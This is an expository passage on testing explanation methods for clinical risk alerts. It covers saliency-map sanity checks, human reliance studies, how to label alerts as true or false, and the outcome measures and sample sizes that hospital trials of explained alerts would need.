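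The best-known tests come from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). In the parameter test, the researchers replaced a trained network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the saliency maps changed. A fully randomized network has learned nothing about the images, so a map that stays the same can't be showing what the trained network learned.

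In the label test, the researchers shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network can do no better than guess on new images. The researchers point out that if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, those explanations could not have shown how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

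Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, the method Kayser and colleagues used for their saliency maps. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers randomized, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, notes that such methods had done very well on other measures of quality. The sanity checks therefore revealed a serious fault that those measures and visual inspection had missed.

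When the researchers randomized the top layers, the pattern of positive and negative weights in the integrated gradients map lost its resemblance to the original almost at once, but the bird was still recognizable. This is because the method multiplies the gradient by the input, so the map retains the input's shape.

The version for alerts could have a similar problem. Temporal integrated gradients multiply the gradient by the change in each result since the doctor's last visit. Even with a randomized network, the largest changes would tend to get the largest weights, although some would wrongly count as lowering the risk. A doctor might find many of the chosen results convincing, because large changes in very ill patients are often worrying. Hardt and colleagues did not report a check with a randomized network, which would have shown how much of the method's precision of 0.57 came from what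 the network had learned rather than from picking out large changes.

A passed sanity check is also easy to overinterpret. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the parameter test to a new image model, found that randomizing the weights changed the saliency maps a great deal, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the weights, since a method could depend on every weight and still describe the model's calculation badly.

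Debugging tests come closer to measuring faithfulness. Researchers plant a known fault and check whether explanations reveal it. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested 15 attribution methods on the classifier that had learned backgrounds, and concluded that the methods could identify this fault. The methods were much worse at revealing wrong labels in the training data. When the researchers flipped 10% of the labels, the attribution maps for a mislabelled image looked much the same as those from a model trained with the correct label.

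The scores also depended on the standard. Under the strict standard, all the weight had to fall on the background, while a looser one accounted for how each method treats a background without an animal. Two methods scored below 0.1 out of 1 on the strict standard but highest on the looser one. Even scoring explanations against a known answer, without clinicians, therefore requires a choice about what counts as correct.

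*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) gives some of the best support for scoring explanations separately from the model. It describes a new set of faithfulness tests and applies them to a model with a planted spurious pattern. The tests identified one method as the most promising for revealing the pattern, and the paper concludes that they can help users choose better explanation methods. A developer could use such tests to narrow a dozen candidate methods to two or three before involving clinicians.

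### When people don't use what the tests find

An explanation can reveal a fault without changing people's decisions. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and the attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. When a model had learned to rely on backgrounds, most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected. Even so, with integrated gradients the median rating was 3 for both faulty and sound models. With the other two explanation methods, it was 2 for faulty models and 4 for sound ones.

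Participants rejected models with other faults much more firmly, but mostly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. A nurse can't yet see whether a prediction about the next morning is wrong. The researchers acknowledge that people might rely less on the predictions in tasks where they lack expertise. Nurses might therefore pay more attention to explanations than these participants did, but they would also have less to check the explanations against.

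In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues randomly divided 200 people into two groups and told only one of them which spurious signals to look for. None of the explanation methods helped the unwarned group detect that a model relied on such a signal. In the warned group, there was evidence that only one method helped, and only when the signal was visible. That method measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user has named in advance. Like the unwarned group, a nurse who receives a false alert has not been told which fault to look for.

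The same study found that feature attributions sometimes pointed to a spurious signal that the model was not using. On a ward, an error like that could make a true alert look unfounded and lead a clinician to dismiss it.

A hospital would be right to refuse any explanation method that fails the sanity checks, regardless of the local PPV or how much staff like the display. But the checks don't measure the two changes in behaviour used in the formula, and they can't detect the false alerts that even accurate risk estimates produce.

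## What would a study in a clinical setting have to measure?

A hospital study would have to measure how an explanation changes the share of true alerts and the share of false alerts that clinicians act on. Many studies of explanations focus on opinions instead. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical decision support, which typically had fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally increased trust and confidence in diagnoses and often added to mental workload, but these findings do not show whether a hospital's nurses would get better at spotting false alerts.

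### Trust, satisfaction and acceptance

In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about written cases before and after seeing AI advice. The advice came alone, with SHAP weights, or with SHAP weights and a clinical interpretation. Clinicians accepted the advice most when it came with the clinical interpretation.

The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is how far a clinician moves from her first answer towards the AI's, as a share of the gap between the two. A weight of 0 means she didn't change her answer, and a weight of 1 means she adopted the AI's. Among residents (doctors still in specialist training), the average weight rose from 0.51 with advice alone to 0.59 with SHAP and 0.73 with the clinical interpretation. Among senior doctors, it rose from 0.34 to 0.57 and 0.73. Scores for trust, satisfaction and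 usability generally rose in the same order.

Weight of advice measures how far a doctor's estimate moves towards the advice, whether the advice is right or wrong, so a higher weight is an improvement only if the advice is good.

A study that reports only how often clinicians follow predictions can make explanations look successful even when clinicians follow many wrong predictions. In a University of Pavia thesis, Orlowska asked clinicians to judge predictions, which came with explanations, about whether COVID-19 patients needed to be in hospital. The clinicians followed 86% of the predictions, although only 50% were correct. If both figures cover the same responses, they must have followed at least 72% of the wrong predictions, even if they followed every correct one. The sample was probably small, since *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a published study from the same project,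 had only 10 clinicians.

Clinicians' opinions of explanations also vary between studies and predict behaviour poorly. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found no significant change in satisfaction, trust or understanding when advice came with an explanation. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for patients shown on a screen. Doctors who said the explanations were more useful were no more likely to have been influenced by them when prescribing.

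### Separating responses to right and wrong advice

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, did the kind of analysis a study of alerts would need, although their participants were not clinicians. They asked 240 members of the public with some experience of used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. An AI system gave a verdict on each car and was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw a written explanation. In the table, the two signal detection measures and the share of correct decisions are calculated from the published rates. A "hit" means that a participant followed correct advice.

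| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| *d′* (discrimination) | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| *c* (response criterion) | −0.39 | −0.49 |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 65% |

Explanations increased the share of correct decisions by about 3 points, which was significant on the preregistered one-sided test. The gain came from participants following right advice significantly more often (first two rows). They caught no more of the wrong advice, and perhaps slightly less. The decisive test was whether explanations changed people's readiness to follow the AI by different amounts when it was right and when it was wrong. This interaction was not significant (*p* = 0.40), and the small rise in *d′* could easily be due to chance.

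As in the melanoma and X-ray experiments, the gain depended on the AI usually being right. If participants had responded the same way to an AI that was right 30% of the time, 49% of their decisions would have been correct with or without explanations.

Mishra and colleagues also tested a display that showed separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details. They chose the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the two verdicts agreed, so agreement was no guide to whether the advice was right. When people could see that the verdicts agreed, they overrode only 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when they saw only the overall verdict. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made no difference. An alert that lists three readings that all point towards deterioration could have a similar effect on a nurse if she treats them as three independent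 warnings.

### What to record for each alert

The main outcomes should be the shares of false and true alerts that clinicians act on. Explanations should reduce action on false alerts without reducing action on true ones. Researchers can calculate *d′* and the criterion from these shares, but *d′* should not replace them. Suppose an explanation reduced action on false alerts from 40% to 20% and on true alerts from 70% to 60%. Discrimination (*d′*) would improve from 0.78 to about 1.10, but a hospital might reasonably reject the explanation because clinicians would dismiss four more of the 40 true alerts.

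| Outcome | How to measure it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Action on false alerts | Visits, repeat measurements, calls and treatments within a set time | Shows whether the explanation saves wasted responses |
| Action on true alerts | The same | Shows whether it makes clinicians miss more patients |
| Time per alert | From opening the alert to the end of the response | Includes both reading time and saved visits |
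| Tests ordered | New blood tests and scans after the alert | Reveals false alerts that became more expensive |
| Harm after dismissal | Delay to treatment, intensive care, cardiac arrest or death after a dismissed true alert | Distinguishes harmless dismissals from dangerous ones |

Researchers have to define what counts as "acting" on an alert before the study begins. They should grade the response on a scale, because a clinician who clicks "dismiss" may still plan to recheck the patient later. The scale could run from no response, through a repeated measurement and a full bedside assessment, to an emergency call.

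A study should also log whether the clinician opened the explanation. Mishra and colleagues did not record whether people had looked at the separate verdicts, so they could not tell those who ignored a disagreement from those who never noticed it.

The study would have to measure the time clinicians spend responding to alerts away from the screen, as well as the time they spend reading explanations. If an explanation takes 10 seconds to read and a visit takes five minutes, the explanation saves time overall if it prevents more than one visit in every 30 alerts. If the study timed only the reading, the explanation would appear to add time.

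To tell harmful dismissals of true alerts from harmless ones, researchers should record what treatment was already under way and how long any further treatment took to start. They should also compare deaths, cardiac arrests and transfers to intensive care among all patients with alerts. This comparison doesn't require anyone to judge which alerts were true.

### Deciding which alerts were false

Classifying alerts as true or false by whether the patient later deteriorated can badly underestimate clinicians' ability to tell them apart when treatment works. Suppose clinicians act on 28 of 40 true alerts and 38 of 95 false ones, a *d′* of 0.78, and their treatment prevents deterioration in 14 of the 28 patients. Those 14 alerts would look false in hospital records, which would then show 26 true alerts, of which clinicians acted on 14, and 109 false alerts, of which they acted on 52. The measured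 *d′* would be only 0.15, and it would fall further if treatment prevented more of the deteriorations.

Alerts are fairly easy to classify for two groups of patients. If the patient deteriorated in the way the model predicted, the alert was true. If the patient received no new treatment and did not deteriorate, the alert was false, because there was no new treatment that could have prevented the deterioration. Alerts are harder to classify for patients who received new treatment and then stayed well. A panel of doctors can review these patients' records and judge what would probably have happened without the treatment.

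*Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) shows how such a panel can work and how uncertain its judgments can be. The alerts flagged unusual treatment decisions after heart surgery, such as a missing drug or laboratory order, rather than predicted events. Fifteen physicians in groups of three reviewed 222 alerts in total. An alert counted as useful if at least two of its three reviewers thought it was, and 121 alerts (55%) met that standard.

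Pairs of reviewers in the same group gave the same answer for 59% to 80% of the alerts. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.18 to 0.60. Where agreement was lowest, a different group of three reviewers might have classified many of the alerts differently.

One of their cases shows why reviewers need more than the model's inputs. The system recommended continuing heparin, a drug that prevents clots, for a patient two days after heart surgery. Only the written notes recorded that surgeons had taken him back to the operating theatre because he was still bleeding, which makes heparin dangerous. Reviewers who saw just the structured data might have approved the recommendation.

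For risk alerts, researchers should ask the panel three separate questions: whether the patient was in danger, whether staff already knew, and whether staff could do anything about it. Hauskrecht and colleagues' question, "Was this alert useful?", combines all three. Researchers should also hide from the panel which explanation the clinician saw. The panel still has to see the treatment, and a burst of activity may persuade reviewers that the patient must have been ill, which would make clinicians seem better at telling true alerts from false ones than they were.

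Even unbiased labelling mistakes by the panel can distort the result. Suppose an explanation reduces action on false alerts from 40% to 30% and leaves action on true alerts at 70%, but the panel mislabels 10% of each kind. In the 1,000-patient example, action on alerts labelled true would fall by about 2 points, from 63.7% to 61.6%, because some of them are really false. The explanation would wrongly appear to make clinicians miss more patients.

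Randomization offers a partial check on the panel's labels. Clinicians see the explanation only after the model has sent the alert, so the share of first alerts that are true should be about the same with every kind of explanation. If the panel finds 30% true in one arm and 22% in another, and chance can't account for the gap, it probably comes from the labels. Later alerts for the same patient are less useful here, because a clinician's response to an earlier alert may have changed the patient's condition.

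### Three explanations and two levels of model quality

At least one arm must receive alerts without explanations. In the experiment with 86 intensive-care doctors, each doctor treated some patients without advice, some after seeing doses that other doctors had prescribed, some with an AI suggestion, and some with an AI suggestion and a list of important features. The AI's suggestions significantly changed prescriptions, but suggestions with explanations had no greater influence than suggestions alone. If the researchers had only compared explained suggestions with no advice, they would have attributed the effect of the suggestions to the explanations.

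A second arm should get the real explanation, and a third an uninformative one of about the same length. On a ward, the uninformative explanation could be "This alert is based on recent vital signs and laboratory results." If both explanations reduced action on false alerts equally, the reduction would not be due to the content of the real one, but might have occurred because clinicians paused for longer before responding.

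A more demanding control would list the patient's three most abnormal recent results, chosen without the model. It could be hard to beat, since the simple odds ratio scored almost as well as the best method in Hardt and colleagues' study. If the list helped nurses as much as the real explanation, the hospital would have little reason to explain the model's calculation to them.

To find out how explanation quality and model quality interact, researchers need to test each of the three explanations at two levels of model quality, which gives six arms. This is easier to do in a simulation, because no hospital should install a model that it knows to be bad. Every clinician could see the same 20 test alerts, 10 true and 10 false, mixed with 20 others. With the better model, the other 20 are all true, so 75% of all the alerts are true. With the worse model, the other 20 are all false, so only 25%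 are true. Clinicians learn the patient's outcome after each alert. Because the test alerts are identical, any difference between the two models in how clinicians respond to them must come from what the clinicians have learned to expect of the model.

This design needs feedback. Mishra and colleagues gave none, so their participants could not learn when the AI was reliable. Ward staff get some feedback, though it is slow and incomplete.

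A live study could vary model quality by using two alert thresholds that a hospital would accept, such as the two for eCARTv5 at Yale New Haven, which had PPVs per stay of 19% and 27%. This would not fully isolate the effect of model quality, because patients above the higher threshold have more worrying readings. Their false alerts may be harder to recognize, even though there are fewer of them.

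### Realistic and enriched shares of true alerts

Simulations usually contain a higher proportion of true alerts than a ward would see, because researchers don't want to show a clinician nine false alerts for every true one. The table gives the number of alerts needed in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement in the earlier signal detection example, where *d′* rose from 0.78 to 1.20, assuming all responses are independent.

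| Share of alerts that are true | Alerts needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 1,710 |
| 30% | about 730 |
| 50% | about 610 |

Raising the share of true alerts from 10% to 30% cuts the number of alerts a study needs by more than half, but raising it from 30% to 50% saves much less. Researchers therefore have little reason to depart from the realistic mix of true and false alerts when a model's PPV is near 30%.

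Clinicians who see many true alerts in an enriched simulation will also probably become readier to act. In theory, this changes only their criterion, but the mix of alerts may affect *d′* too. A nurse who has received eight false alerts in a row may read the ninth explanation less carefully, which would lower her *d′*. An enriched simulation can show whether clinicians are able to use an explanation, but to find out whether they would use it on a ward, researchers need a realistic share of false alerts and enough of them for habits to form.

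A study would also need enough different alerts. In the used-car experiment, differences between cars accounted for almost all of the variation that the statistical model assigned to people or cars. The comparison of wrong advice with agreeing and disagreeing verdicts used only eight cars of each kind. A simulation that showed the same six false alerts to 500 nurses would measure responses to those six very precisely but would provide little evidence about false alerts in general.

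### Clinicians who respond in opposite ways

An average can hide clinicians who do worse with an explanation. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They did this first alone, then with an AI's estimate, and finally with an added explanation that matched parts of the image to parts of earlier scans. The AI's estimate reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. The explanation reduced it further to 14.3, but this second change was not statistically significant.

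Six clinicians did better with the explanation, by up to 7.1 days, and four did worse, by up to 4.6 days. The interval for the average effect, calculated from the ten individual changes, runs from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. One clinician's agreement with the AI rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. The second clinician said the explanations had made them "lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

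Nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about the clinicians beforehand, including their age and experience, predicted who would benefit. Those who improved tended to say afterwards that the explanations had helped, whereas the 86 intensive-care doctors' opinions were unrelated to their behaviour. That difference is hard to interpret because Nicolson and colleagues studied only ten people. Some of the variation between clinicians would have occurred by chance, and practice could have contributed to the improvement because everyone saw the explanations last. The task was also unfamiliar, because the clinicians normally estimate age from measurements.

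A trial needs enough clinicians to account for how much the effect of explanations varies between them. Suppose explanations reduce action on false alerts by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between clinicians. About one clinician in six would then act on more false alerts with explanations than without. Suppose also that each clinician sees some alerts with explanations and some without, and that the study is large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is the same for everyone. With this variation, the chance would fall to about 72% with 35 clinicians and about 55% with 10. Showing more alerts to the same ten clinicians would not solve this, because the study would need more clinicians.

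Nicolson and colleagues also define reliance in a way that accounts for the clinician's own ability. Under their definition, a clinician relies on the AI appropriately if she moves towards its estimate when it is closer to the truth than her own first estimate, or does not move towards it when it is further away. Applying this to alerts would mean asking a nurse to estimate the patient's risk before she saw the alert, which is feasible in a simulation but unrealistic on a busy ward.

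### How many alerts a trial needs

The following calculations use standard formulas and the invented response rates from the earlier examples. To detect a change from one share, *p*₁, to another, *p*₂, with 80% power and a two-sided 5% significance level, each arm needs

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

If clinicians act on 40% of false alerts without an explanation and 30% with one, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 353 false alerts in each arm.

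This assumes the responses are independent, but some clinicians act on most alerts and others on few, so 20 responses from one nurse contain less information than one response from each of 20 nurses. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike responses from the same clinician are. If researchers assign each clinician to one arm, they have to multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the number of false alerts per clinician. With 20 false alerts per clinician and an ICC of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and each arm needs about 690 false alerts from 35 clinicians.

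Showing that an explanation is safe takes many more alerts. Suppose clinicians act on 70% of true alerts without the explanation, and the hospital will accept a fall of less than 5 percentage points. If the explanation has no real effect on this share, researchers need 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.21) / 0.05², or about 1,320 true alerts per arm, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of 5 points or more. This is called a non-inferiority trial.

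| Aim | Alerts needed per arm | Total alerts per arm, if 40 in 135 are true |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a fall from 40% to 30% in action on false alerts | 353 false | about 500 |
| The same, with 20 false alerts per clinician | 690 false | about 980 |
| Rule out a fall of 5 points in action on true alerts | 1,320 true | about 4,450 |
| The same, with 20 true alerts per clinician | 2,570 true | about 8,700 |

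A study can therefore be large enough to show that clinicians dismiss more false alerts but far too small to show that they don't also dismiss more true ones. If the explanation actually lowered the rate at which clinicians act on true alerts by 2 points, which is within the margin, the number needed in the third row would rise to about 3,700 true alerts.

The 5-point margin is a judgement. In the 1,000-patient example, it lets clinicians dismiss two more true alerts in exchange for responding to about 9.5 fewer false ones. That exchange is worthwhile if missing one useful visit is as bad as making three wasted ones, but not if it is as bad as making ten. At ten, the margin would have to be about 2.4 points, and each arm would need about 5,700 true alerts before allowing for clustering.

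Testing whether the effect of explanations depends on model quality requires an even larger study. A simple effect is the difference between two groups, while an interaction is the difference between two such differences and so includes the random error of four groups. Estimating it as precisely requires twice as many groups with twice as many alerts in each, or four times the total. If explanations reduced action on false alerts by 10 points with one model and had no effect with the other, the study would need about 2,820 false alerts, compared with 706 for the simple effect. If the reductions were 10 and 5 points, the interaction would be half as large and the total would be about 11,300. These figures cover only two of the three explanations and ignore clustering.

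### Simulation, silent running and a ward trial

Researchers can't collect all of these measurements in one setting. A simulation is the only safe place to test false explanations, poor models and planted errors. In a simulation room like the one Nagendran and colleagues used, researchers could clip a probe loosely to the mannequin's finger and see whether an explanation that listed low oxygen prompted the doctor to check the probe. But participants in a simulation know that no patient is at risk and that someone is watching, and they don't have other patients waiting.

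In silent running, the model generates alerts and explanations from live records, but staff don't see them, so no one is interrupted. Researchers can then measure the local PPV without the alerts influencing treatment, train the review panel, and count how many false alerts come with an explanation that reveals a visible fault. If only 2 in 100 do, explanations are unlikely to help in this way. Silent running can't show how clinicians would respond.

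A randomized ward trial could assign explanations by alert, by ward or by clinician. Randomizing individual alerts needs the smallest sample, but a nurse who learns from explained alerts that the model often reacts to new tests will remember this when she gets an unexplained one. Randomizing whole wards avoids most of this problem but needs a much larger sample. If each ward contributed 200 false alerts and the correlation within wards were 0.05, the trial would need 10.95 times as many false alerts as it would if alerts were independent, or about 3,870 from 20 wards in each arm. Randomizing clinicians is a compromise, though colleagues on the same ward talk to each other and respond to the same patients.

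A study with two arms of 8,700 alerts each would be large but possible. TREWS, the sepsis system at five hospitals, flagged about 15,800 patient stays a year, so a system of that size could supply enough alerts in a little over a year. Reviewing them would be harder. If three reviewers each spent ten minutes on every alert, the review would take about 8,700 hours, which is a strong reason to send the panel only the cases of patients who received new treatment and stayed well.

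Safety monitoring has to begin with the first alert. In an arm with 1,320 true alerts, a rise of 5 percentage points in the share clinicians dismiss would mean they dismissed 66 more alerts about patients who were deteriorating. An independent committee should be able to stop the trial before that many extra dismissals accumulate.

Two reporting guidelines cover the stages of such a programme. DECIDE-AI applies to early, small-scale tests in live care and covers safety and how staff use the system. CONSORT-AI applies to randomized trials. It was published in 2020 as an extension of the 2010 CONSORT guideline, which the *CONSORT 2025 statement* has since updated, so researchers would have to consult both CONSORT-AI and the 2025 statement. CONSORT also has extensions for cluster and non-inferiority trials.

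Reporting guidelines such as DECIDE-AI help researchers report a study fully, but they don't determine which outcomes it measures. According to *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*, DECIDE-AI's developers considered including user trust but left it out because there is no commonly accepted way to measure it. They also left out the interpretability of a system's output because the output's clinical value may not depend on it. A trial of explained alerts could therefore follow DECIDE-AI without reporting separate results for true and false alerts, unless its protocol required them.
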